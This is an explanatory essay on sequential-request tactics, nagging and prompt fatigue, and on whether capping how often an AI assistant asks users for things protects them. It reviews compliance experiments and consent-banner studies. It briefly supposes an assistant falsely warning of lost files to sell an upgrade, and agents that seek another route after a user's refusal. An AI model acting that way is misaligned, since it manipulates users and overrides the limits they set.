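# Sequential requests, nagging and limits on how often an AI may ask

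## What a limit on asking is meant to prevent

People agree to some requests more readily when another request has come first. Social psychologists call a series of requests that works this way a sequential-request tactic, and have run experiments on such tactics since the 1960s, often with a researcher posing as a charity worker, a pollster or a seller. AI assistants now ask people for things too. A travel assistant asks for a card number and a budget; a coding assistant asks to run a command or read a folder; a shopping assistant may ask for a home address or suggest a paid plan. Someone has to decide how often an assistant may ask, whether that is the company that trains the model, the business that builds a product on it, an employer, a regulator or the user.

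Users who set rules in advance will still have to make some decisions later. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), current systems often make users choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they cannot inspect. A permission that suited one situation may not suit the next, and a rule of "ask me first" leaves each decision to the user when the action comes up. An AI will therefore still ask sometimes, and the simplest way to limit this is to cap the number of requests, for example at three a day. Whether the cap protects anyone depends on what the person who set it wanted to prevent.

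### Requests, compliance and count caps

A request here is any message or prompt in which an assistant asks a person to hand something over or allow something. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define compliance as acquiescence to a request, and they include implicit requests, such as a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning a vote. On their definition, a message counts as a request if the person recognises that they are being urged to act. By that standard, "most people connect their email at this point" is a request, though a program that counted question marks would miss it. The target request is the one the asker ultimately wants granted, whatever comes before it.

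Compliance means saying yes to a request, whether or not the person wants the thing requested. Psychologists distinguish verbal compliance, which is saying yes, from behavioural compliance, which is carrying it out. Someone who promises a charity collector an afternoon's work can still stay at home. With software, the two often happen at once, because clicking "Allow" both gives the answer and grants the access, so the person has no chance to reconsider before acting on it.

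A count cap limits the number of requests in a given period, unlike the limits that developers already write down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, requires an assistant and its user to share a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money, data or access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. The sample record for such a scope has fields for permitted tools, a latest time and a maximum cost, plus a free-text field for anything else, but no field for a number of requests. In one of the document's examples, an assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 for a business trip. The budget limits the traveller's spending however many questions the assistant asks, while a cap of three questions would leave the spending open.

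### Why a yes may not be a considered choice

A person who agrees to a request may not have thought it through. Cialdini and Goldstein point out that people often have to understand, evaluate and answer a request in a short time, which leaves little room for deliberation. Macmillan's *Effects of Others' Requests*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, describes a tendency to comply automatically with small, polite requests, which is stronger when people are distracted. Many people find it hard to refuse even a burdensome request face to face. The habit of agreeing usually serves them well, since most requests are reasonable and favours tend to be returned.

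An assistant's requests often fit that description closely, because they are small and polite and arrive while the person is busy with something else. People presumably find it easier to refuse a dialogue box than to refuse someone face to face. They may find it harder to refuse an assistant that speaks aloud, has a name and remembers last week's conversation than to refuse a dialogue box.

Repeated requests can also make a user's approvals less informative. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permission prompts of coding agents, which are programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's behalf. They argue that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or a deadline, and that designers should not treat it as a stable preference. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed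 that the prompts were all much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." This matters for systems that learn from earlier answers, because a system trained on a tired user's clicks will learn to predict approvals that came from fatigue, and may then stop asking because of them.

Some permission prompts don't give the user enough information to decide. The paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt asking to run setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A rested user with plenty of time could judge it no better than a tired user in a hurry.

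Still, a quick approval is not always a mistake. A developer who confines an agent to a sealed-off copy of a project can approve its requests almost unread with little risk. The developer already made the considered choice when setting up the confinement.

### Three aims that a cap may serve

People who call for a limit on asking may want fewer interruptions, protection from being worn down after a refusal, or freedom from any pressure. The same limit can help with one of these aims but not another.

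The aim that developers state most plainly is to interrupt users less. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults that make the model annoying and less useful. OpenAI warns that if an AI's scope is so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, they could learn to confirm everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some people who face hundreds of prompts in a session switch on a "YOLO mode" that approves every action unseen. A cap on the number of requests addresses this problem directly.

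A limit on asking also blocks some questions that protect the user. When a user asks for a mailbox to be cleared out, an assistant that follows OpenAI's rules should offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and should show the user a list before it unsubscribes from anything. If the assistant has already reached the limit, it must not treat the lack of an answer as approval. It can stop or do only what the user has already approved.

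Limiting how often an AI may ask does not stop it from repeating a request the person has refused. Persistence is asking again for the same thing after the person has said no, and nagging is persistence that keeps interrupting. A cap of one request a day still permits the same refused request every day. To prevent that, a rule has to limit repeats of what the person refused, which means recording each refusal and working out what it covered. Salerno and colleagues explain why it is hard to tell what a refusal covered. When a user blocks one route, agents look for another, and often the user is glad of it. But someone who denies access to a file of passwords may have meant only that file, or may have meant any plan that needs a password. If they meant any such plan, asking for a different file of passwords repeats the refused request, and the researchers think that pushing on in this way can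 be a severe violation of trust.

The last aim concerns pressure, which is anything in the way of asking that raises the chance of a yes without giving the person a better reason to agree. A false deadline is pressure in this sense, but a clear explanation of what a permission is for is not, even though it may well raise compliance. Anthropic forbids Claude to manipulate users against their own interests through false urgency, exploited emotions or threats, and does not let businesses that deploy the model switch that protection off. OpenAI addresses motive by barring its models from pursuing revenue or upselling as goals of their own, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeats the commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. These rules govern what a request contains and whom it serves, and counting requests does not measure either of those things.

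A cap can fully achieve the aim of fewer interruptions and still fail to reduce pressure on the user. Suppose an assistant may make one request a week, and it uses this week's to warn, falsely, that the user's files will vanish tonight without an upgrade. The user has been interrupted only once but has faced a good deal of pressure. Honest requests can also create pressure. Under a cap of two a week, a modest, honest request on Monday may make a larger one on Thursday harder to turn down. A tight cap could even make matters worse, since a designer who is allowed few requests has a motive to make each one broad and forceful.

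A rule probably can't guarantee "no pressure of any kind" in the literal sense, because refusing almost any request causes a person some small discomfort. A workable standard is how much a given way of asking increases compliance, which researchers can measure.

### Three sequences that fit under a low cap

Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, calls a technique sequential if a different request precedes the main one, and gives the everyday examples used here. Foot-in-the-door begins with a small request and moves to a larger one after the person grants it. For example, a wife checks that her husband still plans to paint the hallway, then suggests doing the bathroom as well. Door-in-the-face begins with a large request that the person refuses, then moves to a smaller one. In the comic strip, Blondie comes home in a new hat, shoes and dress, is told that everything must go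 back, and begs to keep the hat. Low-ball secures agreement on good terms and then makes the terms worse, as when a customer decides on a pair of shoes at 40% off and the shop assistant then explains that the pair in her size is not in the sale.

Nobody nags in these scenes. Blondie only implies her first request, by asking her husband whether he likes what he sees. All three sequences would fit within a cap of two requests a day.

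### How to read the results

Researchers test whether a sequence of requests works by randomly dividing people into two groups. One group hears an earlier request and then the target request, while the other hears only the target request. The outright comparison is the percentage of the first group who agree to the target request minus the percentage of the second group who do. It doesn't distinguish agreement that a person would stand by from agreement that the person regrets.

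The rate of agreement to a sequence of requests should be calculated from everyone the researchers assigned to the sequence, including those who walked away after the first request. In a foot-in-the-door experiment, counting only the people who granted the small request would make the tactic look more effective than it is, because those people are unusually agreeable. Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, cautions in its handbook that published totals do not always make clear whom the researchers counted.

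Reviews that pool many experiments often report a correlation, r, instead of percentages. For two groups and a yes-or-no answer, r runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the earlier request made no difference, and a positive value means more agreement after it. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) introduced a way to convert r into two success rates. *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)* (Randolph and Edmondson, 2005) gives these rates as 0.50 + r/2 for the treatment group and 0.50 − r/2 for the comparison group. An r of .10 becomes 55% against 45%, a gap of 10 points. Some writers square r instead, which turns .10 into .01, or "one per cent of the variance", and makes the same result look negligible.

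The conversion assumes groups of equal size and an overall agreement rate of one half. Critics of the display, whom Randolph and Edmondson cite, object that readers take its standardised percentages for the real ones. The general formula for two equal groups shows how far off that can be. If p₁ is the share who agree after the sequence, p₂ the share who agree when asked directly, and p the average of the two, then

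r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2√(p(1 − p))).

When p is one half, the denominator equals 1 and r is the difference between the shares. As p moves towards 0 or 1, the denominator shrinks, so a smaller difference produces the same r.

The odds ratio is the other common measure. The odds of agreement are the number who agree divided by the number who do not. If 55 people in 100 agree after a sequence, the odds are 55/45, or 1.22. If 45 in 100 agree when asked directly, the odds are 45/55, or 0.82. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.49. A value of 1 would mean no difference. The table shows this invented case alongside two others.

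| Agree when asked directly | Agree after an earlier request | Difference | r | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 10 points | .10 | 1.49 |
| 6 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 6 points | .10 | 2.14 |
| 88 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 6 points | .10 | 2.14 |

All three rows have an r of about .10, but that amounts to 10 percentage points only in the top row. The other two rows share an odds ratio of 2.14. Where 6 people in 100 would have agreed anyway, the earlier request doubled the number who agreed. Where 88 would have agreed anyway, it raised the number by about 7%, so reading the odds ratio as "twice as many" would be badly wrong. Cochrane warns against this misreading, which exaggerates an effect most when the outcome is common, say above 20%. Approvals of software prompts can easily be that common.

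The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful figure for someone setting a limit, as long as the direct rate is shown with it. In both of the lower two rows, a difference of six points means 600 more agreements for every 10,000 people asked. Chance also matters more than the tidy figures suggest. With 100 people in each group, the 10-point difference in the top row has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −4 to 24 points, so an experiment of that size could not rule out that the earlier request had no effect.

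## Asking again after a refusal: persistence and nagging

A cap on the number of requests directly limits only repetition, so how much pressure it takes off people depends on how much comes from repetition alone, with nothing else changed between requests. Everyday experience suggests that repetition alone creates a lot of pressure. Children ask for sweets until a parent gives in, and phones offer the same update every evening until somebody accepts it. The experimental results are mixed. In one experiment, almost nobody who refused a favour would grant an equivalent one a moment later, but in others more than 40% of those who refused agreed to the next request.

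### If every request were a fresh start

The simplest model treats each request as a new draw from the same urn. Every request has the same chance p of a yes, no answer affects the next one, and the asker stops at the first yes. The chance that a person refuses n requests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one yes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, two requests succeed about 10% of the time and ten requests succeed 40% of the time.

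| Chance of a yes to each request | After 2 requests | After 10 requests | After 30 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 36% | 89% | 99.9% |

A cap of one request a day allows thirty requests in a month. On this model, someone who refuses a proposal 19 times out of 20 has a 79% chance of agreeing to it at least once in that month.

In the model, repeated requests don't wear the person down, because the thirtieth is as easy to refuse as the first. The asker gains because it can ask again after each refusal and needs only one yes. Many permission prompts work this way. Tapping "Allow" grants access until the user finds the setting that revokes it, while tapping "Not now" only dismisses the prompt until it returns. A user who means to refuse every time but hits the wrong button on average once in a hundred prompts has a 26% chance of granting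 the permission by accident within thirty prompts.

### Why the model is probably wrong

People differ in how willing they are to agree, which is enough to make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose 5% of people agree to a first request. If everyone has a 5% chance of agreeing each time, as the model assumes, about 40% will have agreed after ten requests. But the same 5% could come from a population in which one person in ten has an even chance of agreeing each time and the other nine never agree. In that case, 7.5% will have agreed after two requests and just under 10% after ten, and more requests will never bring the total above 10%.

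When people differ in willingness and nothing else changes, a calculation based on average willingness always underestimates how many people will refuse every time. If p is a person's chance of agreeing to each request, the chance of refusing all n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is a convex function of p, so its average over a mixed population is higher than its value for a person of average willingness. Each round of asking removes some of the people who were inclined to agree and leaves a less willing group for the next round.

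A refusal may also change the person who gives it. They may feel bound to stick to it, feel bad about refusing and want to make amends, or be irritated. These reactions push the next answer in different directions, and a single p cannot represent them.

A more general formula gives each request its own rate. Let q₁ be the share who agree to the first request, q₂ the share of refusers who agree to the second, and so on, with each rate taken among the people who have refused everything so far. The share who agree at some point is then

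1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

This holds whatever people are like, because it only multiplies the shares who refuse at each stage. The later rates are hard to measure, and most experiments stop at q₂. If q₂ is lower than q₁, the second request may still have exerted pressure, because the people who refused the first were less willing to begin with. If q₂ is higher than q₁ even though the willing people have already left, and the two requests are equally easy to grant, then something about having refused probably made people more likely to agree.

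### Two outings on a Saturday

The cleanest test of simply asking again was a side condition in a 1975 study by Cialdini and colleagues. Their main experiment found that door-in-the-face, in which a smaller request follows a refused larger one, raised agreement. One possible explanation was that the asker's persistence showed the need was real. If so, a second request should work even when it is no smaller than the first.

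The researchers asked 24 people to accompany a group of youngsters at risk of falling into crime on a two-hour Saturday trip to a museum. Whatever the answer, they then asked for a two-hour Saturday trip to the zoo with the same youngsters. Eight people agreed to the museum, and seven of them also agreed to the zoo. Of the 16 who refused the museum, one agreed to the zoo. In total, a third of the 24 agreed to the zoo trip, the same share as among people whom the researchers asked only about the zoo.

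The simple model fits badly here. With p at one third, about five of the 16 people who refused the first request should have agreed to the second outing, but only one did. Under the model, the chance of one or none agreeing is about 1 in 70. The second request raised the number who had promised an outing from eight of the 24 to nine, while the model predicts about 13.

Sixteen refusers is still a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 16 runs from under 1% to about 30%, so the follow-up rate could still be fairly high, though not as high as the original one. The two trips also differed slightly, but the difference should have helped the asker, since someone who finds museums dull might have liked the zoo.

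A refusal may also make people less likely to agree when someone else asks later. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which researchers asked 32 people to answer 50 questions, a request large enough to guarantee a refusal. A different public service organisation then asked the same people to answer 30 questions. Only 21.9% agreed, against 33.3% of people who had heard no earlier request. The researchers had predicted this from self-perception theory, which holds that people work out what they are like partly by noticing what they do, so someone who has just refused a survey comes to think of themselves as a person who refuses surveys. The drop may be chance, since 21.9% of 32 people is seven, and the confidence interval around that share runs from about 9% to 40%. But neither of these 1975 results suggests that a refusal makes people more likely to agree to the next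 request.

### When the second favour is of a different kind

Later experiments used second requests that were less like the first, and found much higher rates of agreement among people who had just refused. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), students asked strangers at Stanford University for two favours in a row. The 19 students who completed the task approached 15 strangers each, 285 in all. They asked each stranger to fill in a one-page questionnaire and then, whatever the reply, to drop a letter in a mailbox. The strangers were already walking towards the post office, which was at most 50 yards out of their way.

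On average, 33% of strangers agreed to the questionnaire, and 43% of those who refused it agreed to take the letter. About 62% therefore granted at least one favour, somewhat more than the 55% that the simple model predicts for two requests that each have a 33% chance of success.

The experiment cannot show that refusing the first request caused the rise in agreement from 33% to 43%, because no group of strangers heard the letter request on its own. The researchers chose the two favours because 82 people in an online survey had rated them as about equally large, at 3.00 and 3.16 on a seven-point scale. But strangers on the street may see a bigger difference between stopping to fill in a form and carrying a letter along a route they are already taking. If 50% of strangers would have taken the letter when asked directly, the earlier refusal lowered agreement.

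Newark and colleagues explain the high rate by the discomfort of refusing someone twice. To test this, they asked 101 adults to recall a favour that one person had asked of another, and then to imagine a second request of similar size. People who remembered refusing the first request rated the discomfort of refusing the second at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 4.89 among people who remembered granting the first. Refusing was still uncomfortable the second time, but these ratings are no evidence that it became harder. That would better explain why agreement doesn't fall after a refusal than why it would rise.

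The students in the same research underestimated how many refusers would take the letter, guessing only 18% before they set out. Most people seem to stop asking too early because they take a refusal as a sign that the person is unhelpful. This misjudgement informally limits how often people pester each other, but it gives no reason to hold back to a company that can measure how often users accept its second prompt.

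An experiment Dolinski published in 2011 had the baseline that the Stanford study lacked. The researcher visited 400 students in their dormitories to ask for favours for a blind friend. One favour was to complete a survey of about half an hour for the friend's master's thesis, and the other was to read five pages of a psychology textbook into a recorder. Pilot tests had shown that roughly half of students would agree to either. Half the students heard about the survey first and half about the recording, so each favour served as the baseline for the other.

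Of the 400 students, 195 (49%) agreed to the first favour. Of those who refused, 102 heard the other request on the spot, and 59 (58%) agreed. The remaining 103 heard it two or three days later, and 40 (39%) agreed.

The 58% is striking because it comes from people who had just shown themselves less willing than average. It is the best evidence here that refusing can make a person easier to persuade for a few minutes. Delaying the request removed the advantage and lowered agreement by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 6 to 32), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Guilt towards the blind student would fit this pattern, since guilt fades. So would a feeling that the visitor had offered a choice between two favours and that turning down both would be rude.

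In the dormitories, 58% of refusers agreed to the second request, compared with only 6% in the experiment with the two outings. Both second requests came immediately, from the same person and on behalf of the same people. The most likely explanation for the difference is what the refusal covered. Someone who cannot spare two hours on Saturday for the museum cannot spare them for the zoo, whereas a student who doesn't want to fill in a long survey may not mind reading aloud. But the experiments were carried out decades apart with different favours, and no one in either study randomly varied how similar the two requests were.

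### Asking "why not?"

Some persistent askers repeat a refused request and try to overcome the reason for the refusal. Boster and colleagues tested this technique in 2009 under the name "dump-and-chase". They distinguish a rebuff, which is a flat no, from an obstacle, which is a no with a reason the asker can argue with, such as "I have a class in five minutes". The asker tries to turn a rebuff into an obstacle by asking "why not?", then answers each objection and repeats the request.

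In the first experiment described in PsyBlog's *Don't Take No For An Answer*, researchers asked 60 passers-by to watch a bicycle for ten minutes. When the asker answered refusals with "why not?", 60% agreed. When the request came with an empty reason (will you watch my bike, because I cannot watch it), 45% agreed. When the asker first requested 20 minutes and then came down to ten, only 20% agreed.

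Those comparisons make persistence look more effective than it was. The offer to come down from 20 minutes to ten did worse than simply asking, perhaps because people suspected that the owner would not be back in ten minutes and would leave them stuck with the bicycle. A more useful baseline is the 40% of the "why not?" group who agreed before any arguing began. Arguing raised agreement to 60% by winning over a third of those who had refused. The simple model, with two independent requests at 40%, would have given 64%. Arguing therefore did no better than a second independent request would have, although if refusers really are a more stubborn group, the arguments may explain some of the gain. With about 20 people in each condition, that gain is only about four people.

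In a second experiment, the researchers said they belonged to a theatre troupe that taught students about sexuality, and asked 67 passers-by to hand out brochures the following week. PsyBlog gives the rates as 50% for "why not?", 36% for door-in-the-face, 26% for foot-in-the-door, and 13% for a request with an empty reason. The groups were small, so only the difference between 50% and 13% was statistically reliable.

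Boster and colleagues suspected that persistence might work by suggesting urgency, which would play on people's guilt or sympathy. If that were the main cause, a bare repeat ought to work too, but it failed with the two outings. When objections are answered, the person has to give a reason, sees it answered, and may then find it awkward to keep refusing without one. The conversation itself may also make it harder to walk away. Unlike a fixed pop-up, a conversational assistant can do these things, and it can do them all within a single exchange, which someone counting carelessly might record as one request.

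The table below sets out what people did when someone asked them again.

| Second request | Refusers who agreed | Agreed to a first request |
|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues: a similar outing, at once | 1 of 16 (6%) | 33% |
| Newark and colleagues: a different favour, at once | 43% | 33%, for the other favour only |
| Dolinski: a different favour, at once | 59 of 102 (58%) | 49% |
| Dolinski: a different favour, 2–3 days later | 40 of 103 (39%) | 49% |
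| Boster and colleagues: the same favour, with objections answered | about 33% | 40% |

Most of these figures count people who agreed to a request, whether or not they carried it out. A stranger who accepted the letter, for example, may have thrown it away. The figures also come from favours that people asked of each other face to face, usually for a good cause, and a pop-up for a paid plan is easier to refuse.

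### Prompts that keep coming back

For that reason, nagging by software needs its own evidence. In *Keeping Consumers in the Dark*, Hung (2021) treats nagging as a type of dark pattern, an interface that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Hung identifies two direct harms. Nagging bypasses consent, and it commits "attentional theft" against everyone who sees the prompt, including people who never give in. A cap on the number of prompts reduces the theft of attention, but it protects consent only if repeated prompts change what people choose.

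Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025), in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, present the first published evidence that nagging works without other tricks. Earlier research had mostly tested several tricks at once. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, an account of the project, describes a 2021 experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which an aggressive set of designs more than quadrupled sign-ups for a fake identity-protection service and a milder set doubled them. A regulator cannot tell from such results how much of the harm came from repetition.

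For the newer study, the researchers built an imitation video streaming service with real film titles and artwork, and recruited more than 1,700 people who matched the US adult population. Participants believed they were testing the site before its launch. Signing up involved six privacy choices, such as whether to allow cookies, personalised advertising or the sale of their data. The researchers told half the participants to protect their privacy as much as they could, and the other half chose as they normally would. One version of the site nagged people by repeatedly prompting them to reconsider protective choices they had already made. Other versions hid information, preselected the less private option or demanded extra clicks, and some participants saw a version with no tricks.

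Nagging led people to give up privacy that they would otherwise have kept. It is less clear how well people can resist it when they try. Kugler and colleagues found that obstruction, interface interference, preselection and confusion remained strikingly effective even on participants who were trying to maximise their privacy, but they do not include nagging in that result and report its effect separately.

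The nagging version also prompted people to reconsider only if they had chosen privacy, not if they had given their data away. Asking only one side again can change the outcome without persuading anyone. Suppose people choose the private option 70% of the time at each prompt, regardless of what they chose before. If the site asks once more only after a private choice, the share who end up with privacy drops to 49% (70% of 70%). If it asks once more only after the other choice, the share rises to 91%.

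A large field experiment tested the frequency of prompts separately from this kind of one-sided asking. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) recruited American internet users to install a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners on the websites they visited over about a week. The extension enforced each user's choice wherever it could. The researchers randomly assigned one group to see banners at most once every 10 minutes and another to see them at most once every 60 minutes. The first group saw a banner on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%.

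The more frequent banners did not noticeably change how people answered them. Acceptance was 0.9 percentage points higher in the 10-minute group, rejection was 0.5 points lower, and closing the banner without choosing was 0.3 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance, calculated from the standard error, runs from about −6 to +8 points, so a moderate effect remains possible. About 72% of each group was included in the main analysis of 563 people, so annoyed users do not seem to have distorted the result by leaving. *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026), a later version of the same paper, also reports no significant effect of banner frequency.

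The share of banners that people closed rose by about two percentage points a day over the week in both groups, which looks like fatigue. Farronato and colleagues think it more likely that participants were losing interest in the study, and they note that time was not randomly assigned. They also ran a more detailed analysis that follows the same individuals and separates days in the study from the number of sites visited. In that analysis, the effect of days disappears, while every ten additional sites are associated with about 2.3 percentage points more closing and 2 points less acceptance. Either weariness with banners or boredom with the experiment would produce that pattern.

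About 52% of participants believed that closing a cookie banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. If repeated prompts teach people to dismiss them unread, the result depends on how the designer has chosen to treat a dismissal.

The experiment doesn't show that nagging is harmless, though, because it tested frequency rather than persistence. Each banner concerned a new website, so people answered many similar questions but hardly ever the same one twice. The researchers also caution that the contrast between 30% and 53% may be too small to reveal fatigue. Coding agents that prompt their users hundreds of times in a session are far outside the range they tested.

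More requests lead to more acceptances in total, even if frequency has no effect on each answer. Participants visited about 53 different sites in a week. At the 61% acceptance rate that the researchers measured for a neutral banner, someone who sees banners on 53% of those sites clicks "accept" about 17 times a week, and someone who sees them on 30% does so about 10 times. A cap on requests would therefore reduce the number of acceptances. It would also save time. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner, and Farronato and colleagues value that time at $4 a week for a user who sees one on every site. They estimate that choosing once in the browser would leave users $3.70 a week better off than the best-designed banners would, and 62% of participants said they would prefer such a tool.

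The banner's design made more difference than how often it appeared. Moving the "reject all" button behind an extra click reduced the rejection rate during ordinary browsing by 9 percentage points, or about two thirds.

### When a repeat is likely to get a yes

Across these experiments, asking again seems to work best when the original reason for refusing does not apply to the new request, or no longer applies. The zoo trip met the same objection as the museum trip, while the letter and the textbook recording probably did not. Asking "Why not?" is a way to find the objection and remove it. Survey organisations rely on the same idea when they go back to people who declined an interview, which they call refusal conversion. They typically wait a while, and they may send a different interviewer or offer a larger payment. Some of the people who then agree were simply busy the first time, for example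 cooking dinner. High conversion rates would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of repetition alone, because the interviewer has also changed something that mattered.

People agree to repeated requests for different reasons, which complicates the case against persistence. Someone who was busy on Monday and agrees on Thursday may be entirely content with the answer, unlike someone who agrees only to make the prompts stop. A blanket ban on asking again would protect the second person but deny the first another chance to agree.

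Repeating nearly the same request right after a refusal seems to gain little, but the evidence is suggestive at best because it comes mainly from 16 people. The dormitory experiment gives firmer evidence that a different request, made right after a refusal, can do better than a first request would have. Nagging can change privacy choices, at least when a site nags only the people who chose privacy. The experiments provide very little evidence on whether frequent prompts wear people down over weeks or months, because the longest lasted about a week and most of the face-to-face ones stopped at a second request.

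That gap matters for anyone setting a cap, because software can spread its requests over weeks. If only 2% of people agreed when asked again, the effect would be well within the margin of error of the museum and zoo experiment, and nobody would notice it in a single afternoon. But if 2% of those still refusing agreed at each of thirty daily prompts, 45% of the people who first refused would have agreed by the end, even with a cap of one request a day.

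## Starting with a small request: foot-in-the-door

Foot-in-the-door begins with a person agreeing to a small request, unlike the experiments on asking again, which began with a refusal. It is the shortest kind of escalating sequence, a series in which each request is somewhat larger than the last one granted. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the tactic in 1966, following two experiments in Palo Alto, California, neither of which needed more than two requests. Dolinski thinks these were probably the first experiments on any technique of social influence.

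### Questions about soap

Freedman and Fraser chose a target request that most people would turn down. They telephoned women at home and asked each to let five or six men come in for two hours to count and classify her household products. Of 36 women who had received no earlier call, eight agreed.

Three other groups of 36 women had heard from the same consumers' organisation three days before. In one group, the caller asked each woman to answer eight questions about the soaps she used, and put the questions to her if she agreed. In another, the caller made the same request but told each woman who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would ring back if he needed her. In the third, the caller described the organisation and its survey but made no request. With these extra groups, the researchers could check whether women simply trusted a caller more if they had heard from him before.

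| Earlier call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 12 of 36 (33.3%) |
| Description of the organisation only | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| None | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |

Women who had first answered the soap questions agreed 31 percentage points more often than women who were asked outright (95% confidence interval about 9 to 52). Familiarity explains little of that difference, since women who had only heard about the organisation agreed hardly more often than those who had heard nothing. Promising to answer questions without then being asked them also had little effect, so people may have to carry out the small request before it affects them. The groups are too small to be sure, and the gap between the 52.8% who agreed after answering and the 33.3% who agreed after only promising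 could be due to chance. If carrying out the request does matter, the tactic should suit permission prompts, where one click both accepts the request and carries it out.

Some women did not find the soap questions a trivial request. *The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close rereading of the 1966 paper, points out that only about two thirds agreed to answer them, and that nobody who refused later accepted the visit. All 19 acceptances therefore came from about 24 women, a rate of 79%. This is not comparable with the 22.2% in the group without an earlier call, because the 24 were the more obliging women. If the women who refused the soap questions would have refused the visit anyway, about a third of the obliging women would have accepted it when asked directly. The small request would then have raised their rate from 33% to 79% and had no effect on the other women.

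### A small sign, then a very large one

In the other experiment, the researchers went door to door and made one of four small requests at each home. They asked residents to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, to display a three-inch sign reading "Keep California Beautiful", or to sign a petition to the state's senators on one of those two subjects. Two weeks later, a different person visited, who did not know which request the residents had heard and acted as though there had been no earlier one. This person asked to spend seven to ten days displaying a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard that would hide most of the house.

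| Small request two weeks earlier | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Display a safe-driving sign | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Sign a safe-driving petition | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Display a "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

The tactic worked best when both requests concerned the same issue and the same kind of act. Matching only one of the two was not visibly better than matching neither. But even people who were first asked to sign a petition about the beauty of the state agreed to a sign about driving at nearly three times the usual rate.

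A cap on the number of requests would not have caught this. Even a limit of one request a week, which is strict for software, would have allowed both visits, because they were two weeks apart. If the cap counted each asker separately, each visitor would have made only one request. If it counted each topic separately, there would have been one request about California's beauty and one about road safety.

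The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, though. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks of houses to each request, and neighbours tend to resemble and talk to one another, so 112 residents provide less information than 112 people assigned individually. Their results also include everyone they approached, whether or not the person granted the small request, and Macmillan Learning notes that they never reported how many did. It is therefore unclear whether residents had to agree to the small request for the effect to occur, although the soap experiment suggests they did.

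### Do people come to see themselves as helpful?

Gratitude or a bond with the person asking can't explain an effect that lasts two weeks and persists with a different visitor. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem developed the same idea as self-perception theory, which was also the basis for the 1975 experiment with two surveys. According to Bem, people first look for an outside cause of their behaviour, such as a threat or a payment, and draw conclusions about themselves only if they find none.

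If that is how foot-in-the-door works, an outside reason for granting the small request should remove the effect. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir tested this in 1979. They telephoned people chosen at random and asked for a five-minute interview about pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later a different experimenter asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had not been offered money, 64.3% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had and 45% of people who had not received the first call.

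The reward removed the effect, as the theory predicts, but it also seems to have pushed agreement below the starting point, which the theory doesn't predict. A simpler explanation for the drop may be that someone who has learned that five minutes of answering questions is worth $1.50 doesn't want to give 25 minutes for nothing.

Seymour Uranowitz avoided this problem in 1975 by varying the excuse instead of the pay. A man in a supermarket asked women to guard his shopping bag while he looked for something he had lost. He told some women it was his wallet, a good enough reason for anyone to help, and others that it was a dollar bill. Shortly afterwards, another experimenter dropped a parcel from his bag in front of the same woman. Of the women who had helped over a dollar, 80% told him about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had helped over a wallet and 35% of women who had not guarded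 a bag. Nobody asked the women to mention the parcel, so granting a small request apparently also makes people more likely to volunteer help.

In these experiments, researchers inferred a change of self-image from what people did next. Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured it in 1995. They asked people to spend five to ten minutes helping to prepare an experiment, then had them rate their own altruism as part of a questionnaire, and finally asked them to take part in a long study. On average, granting the small request raised both self-rated altruism and agreement to the long study. But people who had come to see themselves as more altruistic were no more likely to agree than the comparison group. The extra agreement came from people whose view of themselves had not changed.

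A 2003 study by Burger and Caldwell, described in Dolinski (2009), *People in a freezer*, did find the link. A supposed fellow participant asked people to write and sign a short statement in support of the homeless. They then rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire, and these ratings predicted whether they would agree several days later to join a campaign for the homeless. Dolinski suspects that the questionnaire itself may have produced the change, by making people think about their own character when they otherwise wouldn't have.

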